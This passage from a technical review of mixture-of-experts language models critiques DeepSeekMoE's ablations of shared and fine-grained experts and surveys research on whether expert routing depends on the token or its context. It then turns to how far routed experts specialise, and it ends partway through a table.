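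Dai and colleagues also added the two changes one at a time. They first turned one of GShard's 16 experts into a shared expert, so that the router picked 1 of the remaining 15. This improved results on most benchmarks. They then kept one shared expert and split all the experts into halves (1 shared and 31 routed) and into quarters (1 shared and 63 routed). Overall performance rose with each split.

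This sequence leaves out a model with small experts and no shared one. The ablation shows that a shared expert helps when experts are large, and that splitting experts into smaller ones helps when there is already a shared expert. It doesn't show what the shared expert adds once the experts are small, the case that matters for every later model of this type. Other groups have since trained small-expert models with and without a shared expert.

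The splitting experiment also has a confound. There is always one shared expert, but the experts get smaller, so the shared part shrinks from half of the active width to a quarter and then an eighth. In principle, the gains could come from this shrinkage instead of the finer routing.

Another of their experiments makes that unlikely. With 64 small experts, of which 8 ran on each token, they made 1, 2 or 4 of them shared and obtained losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. Four quarter-size shared experts are together as wide as one full-size expert, so the last model has the same shared width as the unsplit model with one shared expert. Its loss is only 0.003 higher than with one small shared expert, a small fraction of the 0.059 by which DeepSeekMoE beats GShard, so most of the improvement from splitting must come from the splitting itself.

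These three losses are also some evidence against the claim that shared experts greatly reduce redundancy. By the earlier arithmetic, four shared experts could free up to 28 of the 64 small experts, compared with 7 for a single one. If the routed experts still held a lot of duplicated common knowledge with one shared expert, using four should have helped. Perhaps a single quarter-size expert already holds all the common knowledge worth sharing. The benefit may also have been cancelled out because, with four shared experts, the router picks only 4 routed experts per token instead of 7.

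A third possibility is that there was almost no room for improvement. The model with two shared experts matched the loss of Dense×16, 1.806. If that is close to the best achievable loss, as Dai and colleagues believe, this experiment could have shown that some number of shared experts was harmful, but could hardly have shown that one was helpful. A test with less training, or with much more data relative to the size of the model, would be more informative. Only one loss is reported for each setting, so differences of 0.002 or 0.003 could also be chance variation between training runs.

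Dai and colleagues chose a ratio of one shared expert to three active routed experts for their larger models because of the 0.002 advantage, which they call marginal. DeepSeek abandoned the ratio in V3 and V4.

### Masking the experts that match a token best

To measure redundancy among the routed experts, Dai and colleagues masked a fraction of them for each token in the trained model, starting with those with the highest router scores, and let the router choose from the rest. If other experts hold the same knowledge, they should be able to replace the masked ones. The researchers compared the model with GShard×1.5 because both had a loss of 1.808 before masking.

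DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more. Dai and colleagues conclude that its routed experts are harder to replace and therefore less redundant.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because masking a sixteenth of the experts removes a similar share of a token's usual experts in both models. It removes 1 of GShard's 16 experts and about 4 of DeepSeekMoE's 63 routed experts, so a token loses one of its usual two in GShard and four of its usual seven in DeepSeekMoE. DeepSeekMoE also keeps its shared expert throughout, which should if anything reduce the damage, so its greater sensitivity to losing routed experts is more notable.

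But the two models differ in both granularity and sharing, and the difference in granularity alone could explain the result. An expert in GShard×1.5 is six times as wide as one in DeepSeekMoE, and a wide expert that covers many subjects is more likely to be useful for a token that the router usually sends to other experts. If so, the test supports the claim about splitting but provides no evidence about shared experts, even though they were meant to reduce the redundancy it measures.

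The choice of GShard×1.5 also favours the conclusion. It has 2.83 billion expert parameters to DeepSeekMoE's 1.89 billion, yet the two models predict equally well. By this measure GShard×1.5 has spare capacity, so it is very likely to be more robust to losing some of its parameters. Matching the models by size would have created a different problem, because their losses would have started 0.059 apart. It would have been better to run both comparisons.

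Masking the top-scoring experts also shrinks the routed part of the layer's output, unless Dai and colleagues recomputed the softmax after masking, which their description leaves open. The replacement experts have lower router scores, and this version of the design doesn't rescale the scores of the selected experts. The more a router concentrates its scores on a few experts, the more the output shrinks when those experts are masked. A model could therefore look less redundant because its router's scores are more concentrated, even if the replacement experts hold much of the necessary knowledge.

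Even without these problems, the result would concern only overlap, which is half of the definition of specialisation. An expert with knowledge of chemistry, cricket and contract law that no other expert had would be very hard to replace, but it would not be focused. The result also fits the rival account, in which routed experts supply something tied to the token and the shared expert adapts it to the surrounding text. If only a few experts hold what the model knows about the word "bank", masking them harms the model's performance whether or not their contribution changes between texts about rivers and texts about loans.

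### Removing the shared expert

Dai and colleagues disabled the shared expert and let the router pick an eighth routed expert instead, which kept the amount of computation the same. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which means the model gave the correct next token only about 55% of its earlier probability, on a geometric average. They conclude that the shared expert holds "fundamental and essential knowledge" that the routed experts lack, and call it irreplaceable.

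Without the shared expert, the model's loss of 2.414 was far worse than the small dense model's 2.060, even though it still ran eight quarter-size experts per layer, equal to two standard FFNs. Those eight came from a pool almost sixteen times as large as the dense model's only FFN. This suggests that the removal disrupted the model as well as depriving it of knowledge, especially as the test presumably removed the shared expert from all nine layers at once.

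A defender of the original conclusion could answer that the lost knowledge is the kind that even a small dense model has. A model without basic grammar would do worse than a small one that has it, however many rare facts it retained. The loss alone can't distinguish this explanation from disruption, but training the damaged model a little further would help. If the loss quickly returned to about 1.8, the remaining experts must have already held most of the knowledge. A slow recovery would mean that they had to learn it.

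The swap kept the amount of computation equal, but the two experts also had unequal weights. The shared expert's output has a weight of 1, whereas the routed experts' scores add up to one, so the eighth-highest, which belonged to the added expert, can't be more than 1/8. Routed experts may learn larger outputs to compensate, but the added expert had the lowest score of the eight, and for most of its training the model had used it on other tokens.

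GShard reached a loss of 1.867 without ever having a shared expert, so an MoE model doesn't need one to predict well. Routed experts can evidently learn enough of the knowledge common to all tokens when there is no shared expert to hold it. The shared expert in DeepSeek's model is irreplaceable in the sense that the model was trained to depend on it and fails without it.

That is still modest evidence for part of the argument about redundancy. If the routed experts had kept full copies of everything in the shared expert, removing the shared expert should have done less harm. But the test can't identify what the shared expert contributes. It could hold facts and rules that apply everywhere, or it could do most of the layer's contextual processing, and either would make the loss jump. It could also do many unrelated jobs, which would make it at least as hard to do without as if it did only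 one, so the jump in loss doesn't show that the shared expert has a focused function.

### Running fewer routed experts

Dai and colleagues next varied the number of active routed experts in the trained model from 3 to 7. With 4, the loss was still comparable to GShard's. They take this as evidence that DeepSeekMoE acquires knowledge "more accurately and efficiently", since it needs fewer experts to retrieve stored knowledge.

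Dropping three of the seven routed experts raised the loss by about 0.06, a tenth of the increase from removing the shared one. This ratio doesn't show how much knowledge each expert holds, because the three dropped experts are the ones with the lowest gate weights. Together they have at most three sevenths of the total weight, and possibly much less. If their weights are close to zero, dropping them will barely change the model's output, whatever knowledge they hold. Along with the masking test, this result suggests that a token's few best-matching experts account for most of what the routed experts contribute. Focused experts would naturally produce this pattern, but so would a router that puts most of the weight on a few experts.

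The comparison with GShard is also uneven. DeepSeekMoE started 0.059 ahead, and the test shows that it can use three fewer experts before it loses that lead, while GShard used its usual two experts throughout.

Dai and colleagues therefore trained a new model from scratch with 1 shared and only 3 active routed experts. Its active experts add up to the size of one standard FFN, half as much as in GShard, but it still beat GShard on the benchmarks. This is the most convincing of their tests, because it didn't involve removing experts from a model that had learned to rely on them. The result also held at a much larger scale, as the following figures show for three models trained on 245 billion tokens each.

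| Model | Shared and routed experts active | Active parameters | Pile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard 137B | 0 + 2 | 21.6 billion | 1.961 |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | 4 + 12 | 22.2 billion | 1.876 |
| DeepSeekMoE 142B, half activated | 2 + 6 | 12.2 billion | 1.888 |

The half-activated model beat GShard on every benchmark that Dai and colleagues report except RACE-high, a reading comprehension test, where it scored 42.6% against 43.5%. Halving the active experts raised the loss by only 0.012. The model has 4% more total parameters than GShard, which is surely too small a difference to explain its better scores.

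These results are good evidence that the design uses its active parameters more efficiently. Dai and colleagues also treat the efficiency as confirmation of expert specialisation, but their own point about flexible combinations offers another explanation. With small experts, the router can assemble a network that suits each token much more closely, and the precision may come from the combination rather than from the individual experts. Similarly, twenty-six letters can express far more than twenty-six ready-made words, though the letter "e" has no fixed meaning across words. If small experts resemble letters, splitting experts makes the layer more precise while leaving each expert with less of a function of its own.

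### What DeepSeek added later

The 2024 specialisation tests measure either average loss on the Pile or benchmark scores. None of them compares the same token in different contexts, so they can't show whether the router selects different experts when the context changes, or whether a selected expert changes what it does. A model whose routed experts each had one fixed function could get the same results as a model whose experts' functions all depended on the surrounding text.

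The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* comes slightly closer to the question by breaking down expert use by domain. It compares two models with 16 billion parameters, one trained with the usual balance loss and one with the bias method that replaced it. For different parts of the Pile, it records each expert's load divided by the load it would have if all experts ran equally often. The loads varied more from domain to domain in the model without the balance loss, which the report interprets as greater specialisation.

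This experiment supports their argument for balancing over whole batches. Doing so also improved performance slightly at both model sizes. With 1 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with a penalty on imbalance within each text, and 2.253 with either the bias method or a penalty on imbalance across whole batches. With 3 billion parameters, the first method gave 2.085 and the other two gave 2.080. The match between those two suggests that the improvement comes from allowing imbalance within a text, not from the bias method itself.

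The experiment is limited as evidence about the design itself. It compares balancing methods, so it can't show what a shared expert contributes to the specialisation of the others. It also records only which experts are selected. Source code contains far more brackets and line breaks than an encyclopaedia does, so an expert that was always selected for brackets, in any kind of text, would look like a specialist in code.

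DeepSeek has kept shared experts in its later models, but this is weak evidence that they do what Dai and colleagues claim, because there is also an engineering reason for them. Large MoE models spread their routed experts over many devices and have to send each token's hidden state to the right ones. Li explains that DeepSeek-V2 runs the shared experts during this communication, when the hardware would otherwise be partly idle. To limit the traffic, DeepSeek-V2 also restricts each token's routed experts to a few devices, which rules out many of the combinations that the argument for splitting experts relies on. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar limit on the number of machines, and *DeepSeek-V4* removed it.

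Li reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared expert and instead relies on balancing over very large batches to let commonly needed abilities develop among the routed experts. Secondary accounts still present DeepSeek's explanation as fact. For example, Wang and Kantarcioglu point out missing ablations for other parts of DeepSeek's models, but they simply state that shared experts capture common knowledge and reduce redundancy, and don't include the claim among their open questions.

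## Whether the choice of experts follows the token or its context

None of DeepSeek's specialisation tests compared one token in two contexts. Researchers outside the company studied the effect of context and at first found almost none. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that a token goes to the same few experts whatever text surrounds it, and that these assignments stabilise early in training. Later measurements show that context does change the selection, sometimes by several experts out of eight, although the token itself remains a strong influence.

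### OpenMoE's evidence

The main OpenMoE model has 8 billion parameters and 32 routed experts in each MoE layer, two of which run on each token. Xue and colleagues counted how often each expert ran on different kinds of text. Tokens from books, code and web pages all spread fairly evenly over the experts. Natural languages differed more. Simplified and traditional Chinese, for example, both favoured experts 5 and 16. Individual tokens differed most. The token "ed", which ends both "preferred" and "led", went mainly to a few fixed experts, and so did "an", which can be a word or the start of "another".

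The tokens most often routed to the same expert also resembled one another. Expert 31 often ran on "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30 on "have", "has" and "had". This could make an expert look like a specialist in a subject. Expert 21 ran often in code and mathematics, which Xue and colleagues traced to its frequent use on tokens such as "=" and line breaks, which are common in those texts.

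To find out when the preferences form, the team compared versions of the model saved every 200 billion training tokens. The preferences for "ed" and "an" barely changed from one version to the next, even though the team had meanwhile cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective. They argue that an expert gets good at the tokens it usually receives, so sending one of those tokens to another expert raises the loss, and training pushes it back. They infer that the router settles during the warm-up phase, at the very start of training. But the comparison shows only that the preferences form within roughly the first fifth of training, because the first saved version presumably comes after 200 billion of the model's 1.1 trillion training tokens.

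The evidence for context independence is weaker. Counting a token's experts over a whole corpus doesn't show how the model chooses among them each time. If "ed" is usually routed to two of the same four experts, the context could still determine which of the six possible pairs runs. The tokens chosen are also a weak test. "Ed" nearly always marks a past tense or a participle, so a router that followed grammatical function perfectly would also treat it the same way almost everywhere. A word with several unrelated meanings would have been a harder test.

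### Routing by the token alone

If context made no difference to the selection, a lookup table could replace the router. Xue and colleagues draw this conclusion and propose removing the trainable router after warm-up. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* replaces the trainable router with a fixed hash function from the start, which needs no extra parameters or balance loss. According to the paper, this compares favourably with the Switch Transformer, which learns its routing.

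Dai and colleagues found the opposite order: their hash-routed model reached a loss of 1.932 and the Switch Transformer 1.881, against 2.060 for the dense model. Choosing experts by the token alone therefore gave

$$\frac{2.060 - 1.932}{2.060 - 1.881} = \frac{0.128}{0.179} \approx 72\%$$

of the gain from learned top-1 routing. This figure is about selection only, since hash-routed experts can still use the context in the hidden state.

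Context may not account for all of the remaining 0.051, because a learned router has other advantages over a hash function. It can group similar tokens without using context, as OpenMoE's router did with "can", "will" and "would". A hash function groups tokens arbitrarily, so with a vocabulary of 8,000 entries and 16 experts, each expert would get about 500 unrelated entries. It also can't adjust the load, so an expert that happens to receive a very common token gets far more traffic than the rest. In the Switch Transformer, context can also affect the gate weight, which scales an expert's contribution, even where it doesn't change which expert runs.

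The comparison could also underestimate the benefit of context-dependent selection, because learned routing has drawbacks of its own, such as the balance penalty and the unstable early phase of training. A third model that learns a fixed expert for each vocabulary entry would separate the effects of grouping and context. Its advantage over the hash-routed model would measure the benefit of grouping tokens sensibly, and the gap between it and the Switch Transformer would come closer to measuring the benefit of context.

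The hash-routed early layers of *DeepSeek-V4* give only limited support to token-based routing, because they replaced dense FFNs rather than layers with learned routers. Dai and colleagues had kept the first layer of their 16-billion-parameter model dense because its load took especially long to balance. A hash function avoids that problem. It also loses little information at this depth if, as seems likely, the hidden state is still close to a plain representation of the token. DeepSeek kept learned routers in all the later layers.

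### Many versions of one program

Hayashi and colleagues compared the experts that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B picked at matching positions in different versions of the same C program. The model runs 8 of its 256 routed experts on each token in each of its 40 layers. They generated 851 complete programs from a single prompt by letting the model branch wherever it was very uncertain about the next token. They compiled the programs and grouped those that produced identical assembly code. Programs in the same group differed almost only in comments and blank lines. They then aligned pairs of programs and calculated the Jaccard similarity between their sets of experts at each matching position.

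| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
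| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| Mean | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.179 | 0.175 |

Numbers of experts are easier to interpret. Two sets of eight that have $s$ members in common have a Jaccard similarity of $J = s/(16-s)$, so

$$s = \frac{16J}{1+J}.$$

The mean of 0.649 corresponds to about 6.3 experts in common out of 8, 0.483 to about 5.2, and 0.175 to about 2.4. These conversions slightly overestimate the average overlap, because the average of the Jaccard values is a little larger than the Jaccard value of the average overlap.

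When the token stays the same but the program changes, nearly three of the eight experts are replaced. Changing only the comments and blank lines still replaces between one and two. Changing both the token and the program replaces more than five, so in this experiment the token influences the choice of experts more than its context does.

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the token dominates in the input layers and context in the middle ones. Their table supports the first claim well, but the second overstates the role of context. In layer 14, two different programs still have about 5.2 experts in common where the token is the same and 2.9 where it differs. The gap is wider in layer 0, where the figures are 6.6 and 1.5. Part of the narrowing by layer 14 may come from experts that are used heavily throughout the task, such as that layer's most used one. A single prompt is not enough to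 tell whether such an expert responds to C code about sorting or runs on nearly everything.

The contexts here are also unusually alike. All the programs answer the same request, and many are nearly identical, so an overlap of 5.2 experts is probably higher than it would be for a word in two unrelated texts. The researchers' data on 20 pairs of diverging programs also suggest this. Just after two programs split, positions with the same token had a similarity of 0.578, or 5.9 experts in common. After another 200 tokens, the similarity was 0.294, or 3.6 experts in common. Only about 2% of positions still matched by then, so the mix of tokens may have changed. But within equivalent programs, similarity by type of token ranged only from 0.522 for numbers to 0.685 for keywords, so a different mix is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

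These results come from one model and one coding task, and the alignment covered only about 26% of positions. The recordings leave out the shared expert, so they don't show how its output changes with context.

Hayashi and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE's result differs because Xue and colleagues plotted only one layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xue and colleagues say that they saw no significant differences across layers. The layer they plotted is also well away from the input. It is the third MoE layer in a model with one MoE layer in every six layers, which puts it between the 13th and 18th transformer layers. The results may conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. If a token kept five of its eight experts from one program to the next while the other three changed with the context, a plot like OpenMoE's would still show a clear preference for a few experts.

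### Word senses and fixed markers

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on about 1,000 pairs of ordinary sentences from Words-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, in either the same sense or different senses. "Carry" means the same in two sentences about camping gear, but something else in "sound carries well over water". Each prompt gives a sentence, asks for a definition of the target word, and ends with the opening of an answer that repeats the word. The text just before this last mention is the same for every sentence, so any difference in routing at that mention must come from the earlier sentence.

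They tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two Mixtral models, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. After a correction for chance overlap, each model used more of the same experts when the word's sense was the same than when it differed ($p < 0.001$ for each). The difference was largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size.

The effect is statistically clear but small, a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical sets of experts. In DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256 routed experts, a difference of 0.05 would amount to about 0.4 of an expert. The full effect of context could be larger, because the context differs within both pairs of sentences being compared, and the test measures only the extra change that comes with a new sense. Even this extra change may have more to do with subject than with sense, since two sentences that use a word in the same way are also more likely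 to be about similar things.

A second test changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. In "My last show was glorious!", the researchers replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which means nearly the same, or with "notable", which doesn't. The near-synonyms shared more experts in all six models. This is good evidence that routing follows meaning, but weak evidence that it depends on context. OpenMoE's router grouped "can" with "would", and a lookup table that grouped "glorious" with "splendid" would produce the same result without using the rest of the sentence.

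Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, studied much longer contexts. They had models solve each of a set of mathematics problems 64 times and compared the routing at fixed markers, using a version of the Jaccard measure that takes gate weights into account. In a Qwen model, the routing at the token that ends the answer identified the problem, with fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours belonging to a different one. In a gpt-oss model, the routing at the marker that opens the final response separated low, medium and high reasoning effort, with less than 1% confusion.

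Here the fixed token is the one the model is about to produce, not the one it is processing, so the Qwen model's routing may differ between problems partly because their answers end in different tokens. This is less of a concern for the gpt-oss marker, which spans three tokens, because the model always predicts the second and third from the same input token. Low confusion also doesn't imply a large change in routing, since a small difference is enough to tell the problems apart if it is consistent.

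### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang and colleagues use the linearity of the router $P$ to limit how far the scores of two hidden states can differ. Let $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}'$ be the difference between the states, and let $\Pi_r$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the hidden states in a sample of text. Then

$$\lVert P\mathbf{d} \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r \mathbf{d} \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I - \Pi_r)\mathbf{d} \rVert.$$

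The proof splits $\mathbf{d}$ into the part along the main directions and the part outside them, then applies the triangle inequality. The first term on the right is the router's sensitivity to the main directions times the distance between the two states along them. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small if the states hardly vary along them. Two states that are close together therefore get mostly the same experts, except when expert scores are nearly tied.

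Wang and colleagues go further and call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts. But their own measurements include distant pairs with similar scores, so similarity isn't necessary. The bound holds for any linear router, even a random one, so it can't show whether routing follows the token or the context. That depends on how far a change of context moves the hidden state in directions that affect the router's output.

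They expect the hidden state to depend mostly on the token in early layers and more on context in later layers, as attention mixes in information from other positions. To test this, they put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about code, and recorded which experts ran in gpt-oss-20b, which has no shared experts. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in an everyday and a medical context gave a similar result. These are single examples, so they show that the effect occurs but not how common or large it is. The change across layers agrees with the results from Qwen3.5.

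Another of their results concerns load balancing. Suppose that every hidden state in a batch is the sum of a part $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ that all tokens share and a part $\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$ of its own. The scores are then $P\boldsymbol{\mu} + P\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$. If $P\boldsymbol{\mu}$ favours certain experts, every token leans towards them and the load becomes uneven. For a simplified balance loss and small scores, Wang and colleagues prove that a router close to the minimum must satisfy

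$$P\boldsymbol{\mu} \approx c\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)^{\top}$$

for some number $c$. The shared part then raises every expert's score equally and has no effect on which ones run.

The shared part $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ depends on which tokens the balance loss compares. If the loss balances load within a single text, the tokens all share the text's subject, so the subject is part of $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and training pushes the router to ignore it. In a batch of many different texts, the subject varies and can influence the choice of experts. DeepSeek argues for balancing over whole batches for the same reason. A balance loss over narrow batches could therefore make routing look token-based even if the hidden states contained a lot of contextual information.

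The evidence from trained models is consistent with the theorem but doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing method. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balance loss, hidden states become more alike with depth, and the router gives less weight to the direction they share. Trinity-Mini, which uses the bias method, shows no such suppression, but its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so there is less to suppress. Its developers also used a different optimiser.

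Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's context independence comes from insufficient training. OpenMoE was certainly a weak model. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored about 26% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. But its token preferences hardly changed over hundreds of billions of training tokens, so further training would have had to change a stable pattern. Xue and colleagues also found the same strong preferences in DeepSeekMoE, whose 16-billion-parameter version was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The researchers measured different things, which seems at least as likely an explanation. OpenMoE's vocabulary of 256,000 entries may also have contributed, because words from different languages usually get separate entries, which leaves less ambiguity for context to resolve.

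Context includes how a text is written as well as its subject matter. Wang and colleagues ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 language models had written to the same 30 mathematics problems. The most-used experts overlapped by only about 60% between two writers' solutions to the same problem, no more than between one writer's solutions to different problems. The way a text is written evidently affects the selection of experts about as much as the problem it solves.

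In some layers, neither the token nor the subject seems to matter much. When gpt-oss-20b read its prompt, the last layers selected almost the same experts for an exam question as for an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts, but by much more on text that included the model's answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers already represent the coming output, which in this model starts with a standard formula. They found no comparable overlap in a model without reasoning training. A study that records only prompts may therefore underestimate how much the selection of experts varies.

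### The part of the hidden state that reaches the router

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, make the question about the hidden state more precise. They split it exactly into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't:

$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{u}^{\text{vis}} + \mathbf{u}^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P\,\mathbf{u}^{\text{blind}} = \mathbf{0}.$$

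The visible part is the projection of $\mathbf{u}$ onto the span of the router's vectors, and a singular value decomposition of $P$ gives a basis for that span. The blind part is the remainder, which the selected experts still receive.

They applied this to six models and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the highest-scoring expert from each part. From the visible part, the probes predicted the current layer's expert with about 99% accuracy, as expected, but the next layer's with only about 35%. From the blind part, they predicted the next layer's expert with 65–75% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's router uses different information, and that the experts and attention in between make some of the blind information visible to the next layer's router.

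They also probed both parts for the text's language and the token's position and identity. In every model, the blind part held more information about all three, most clearly in the middle layers. They conclude that routing in the core of the network bypasses such surface features. This seems to contradict the strong effect of the token in Qwen3.5.

One problem with this conclusion is that the two parts differ in size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so the visible part has at most 128 independent directions and the blind part at least 1,920. A probe has at least fifteen times as many directions in the blind part and would probably find more of almost any feature there. A fair comparison would use random subspaces of the same size as the visible part. The two parts also overlap in content. The blind part predicted even the current layer's expert with about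 67% accuracy, although it can't influence that choice. A feature can therefore be easier to find in the blind part and still be closely related to the selection.

The visible part also includes any direction that raises all the experts' scores equally, even though it has no effect on which experts run. By the load-balancing theorem, a balance loss should push whatever all the tokens have in common into such directions.

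Another experiment is more persuasive because it uses the same number of groups for both parts. Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each of several middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, separately for each part, and collected the tokens that stayed together across layers. Samples of ten tokens from such a group contained on average 1.1 distinct tokens for the blind part, 1.4 for the full hidden state and 4.3 for the visible part. The blind part's groups were therefore mostly repetitions of a single token. The router receives a signal that groups different tokens by something they share, often meaning. One set of tokens with the same sequence of experts contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. But repetitions are also common in the visible part's groups, so the signal still carries some token identity.

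This suggests a way to reconcile the findings. In hundreds of versions of one C function, a token such as "int" has the same role nearly every time, so a router that responded only to a token's role would appear to respond to the token itself. Distinguishing the two requires text in which the same token has different roles.

Ye and colleagues tested this with the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts. They traced the highest-scoring expert through all 48 layers for 500 colons, which introduced a list or explanation, separated hours from minutes, or marked the type of a variable in code. Plotted with the experts in the same order, the three uses followed visibly different paths. This rules out routing by the token alone, because the token is the same throughout. It doesn't prove that the router responds to the colon's function, because the surrounding text also differs. Type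 annotations appear in code, and times often appear in schedules and server logs.

### Selection with and without shared experts

Context changes the selection both in models with shared experts and in models without them. The main results on particular models are as follows.

| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts (active) | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE 8B | 1 | 32 (2) | Strong token preferences | Xue and colleagues |
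| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2 | 64 (6) | Strong token preferences | Xue and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 8 (2) | No clear token preferences; selection varies with word sense | Xue and colleagues; Olson and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 256 (8) | Selection varies with word sense | Olson and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 128 (1) | Selection varies with word sense | Olson and colleagues |
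| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 256 (8) | Nearly 3 of 8 experts change between programs | Hayashi and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 32 (4) | Experts for "apple" diverge in later layers | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 128 (8) | Colon follows different paths by use | Ye and colleagues |

OpenMoE counts as having a shared expert because each of its MoE layers includes an FFN that runs on every token. In the first three rows, both models with a shared expert showed strong token preferences, and Mixtral, which has none, did not. This could suggest that an always-active expert makes the router's choices depend more on the token than on its context. Xue and colleagues offer another explanation. They suspect that Mistral started Mixtral from copies of a trained dense model, so its experts began almost identical and its hidden states already carried rich contextual information.

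The word-sense results also count against the idea that shared experts keep routing tied to the token. DeepSeek-R1 has a shared expert, yet Olson and colleagues found the clearest and most consistent effect of word sense in its middle layers. This is not evidence that sharing makes selection more sensitive to context, because DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral 8x7B differ in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts, while Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and 8 experts. A router with only eight experts may have to send two senses of a word to the same expert even if its scores separate them clearly. The models also differ in training data, training length and load-balancing method.

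Ye and colleagues probed six models, two with shared experts (GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and four without, and found the same main patterns in all six. If shared experts had a large effect on what drives the router, it might have been visible even in such a mixed group, but a moderate effect could easily be hidden by other differences between the models. Measuring the effect would require training two models that differ only in whether one of the small experts is shared, then comparing how they route the same words in the same pairs of contexts, which none of these studies did.

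## What a small routed expert specialises in

Even if a router sends the same token to different experts in different texts, each expert could perform a single function whenever it runs. Splitting experts into smaller ones should have two opposing effects on this kind of specialisation. A smaller expert has less capacity for unrelated functions, but it also runs alongside more experts, so several small experts may share a function that one large expert would have performed alone.

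### Room, crowding and joint action

Suppose an expert has 4,000 intermediate entries and uses 1,000 each for chemistry, cricket, contract law and cookery. The router can't run the chemistry entries without the rest. If the expert is split into four experts of 1,000 entries, training could give each subject its own expert, as Dai and colleagues hope. But training could also give each small expert 250 entries for each subject, because splitting only limits an expert's size.

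Text also contains far more kinds of material than a layer has experts, so each expert has to serve many kinds. Lasy and colleagues call the fine-grained kinds micro-domains, such as anatomy and diseases within medicine. They argue for the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, according to which unrelated micro-domains share an expert. Under the alternative, which they call the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are all related, so the expert is still focused.

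Their main reason is that two micro-domains that rarely appear together can share weights without interfering, while related ones often appear together and are better kept apart. They also cite load balancing, which spreads each subject's tokens over many experts if the batches are narrow. OLMoE's batches had 4 million tokens, which should cover many subjects, so this argument applies there only if its developers computed the load-balancing penalty over smaller portions of each batch.

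Experts can act jointly in two ways. In the first, each expert has one describable job. Suppose that one raises the probability of past-tense verbs and another raises the probability of cooking words. When both run, "boiled" gets the most support, although neither expert has the job of producing it. In the second, each job belongs to a combination of experts. If a layer runs two of its four experts at a time and uses each of the six possible pairs for a different job, every expert takes part in three jobs, and perhaps none has a describable job of its own.

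Addition limits how far this second form can go. If the four experts always output the same vectors $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, then

$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})+(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c})+(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})+(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}),$$

so training can't set the outputs of the six pairs independently. Likewise, the billions of selections possible with 64 experts would all be weighted sums of the same 64 vectors. The pairs can do six independent jobs only if A outputs something different alongside B than alongside C. A has no direct information about its partner, but it receives the same hidden state that the router used to select them both, so this is possible. A would then have a context-dependent function. Joint action is therefore compatible with intrinsic specialisation when the parts make sense on their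 own, and incompatible with it when they don't.

### Clean neurons and labelled experts

Herbst and colleagues make the strongest case that routed experts have focused roles. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones, using probes to recognise concepts from a network's internal activity. The 58 concepts included parts of speech, subscripts in LaTeX and function calls in code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves and trained a probe on those neurons alone, with $k$ from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept, but if the probe needs dozens, they probably respond to other concepts too.

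With a single neuron, the MoE experts often scored near-perfectly, while the dense models did much worse. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Among the MoE models, those that ran a smaller fraction of their experts scored higher. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic, meaning each responds to fewer unrelated concepts.

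| MoE model | Shared experts | Routed experts (active) | Width of each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
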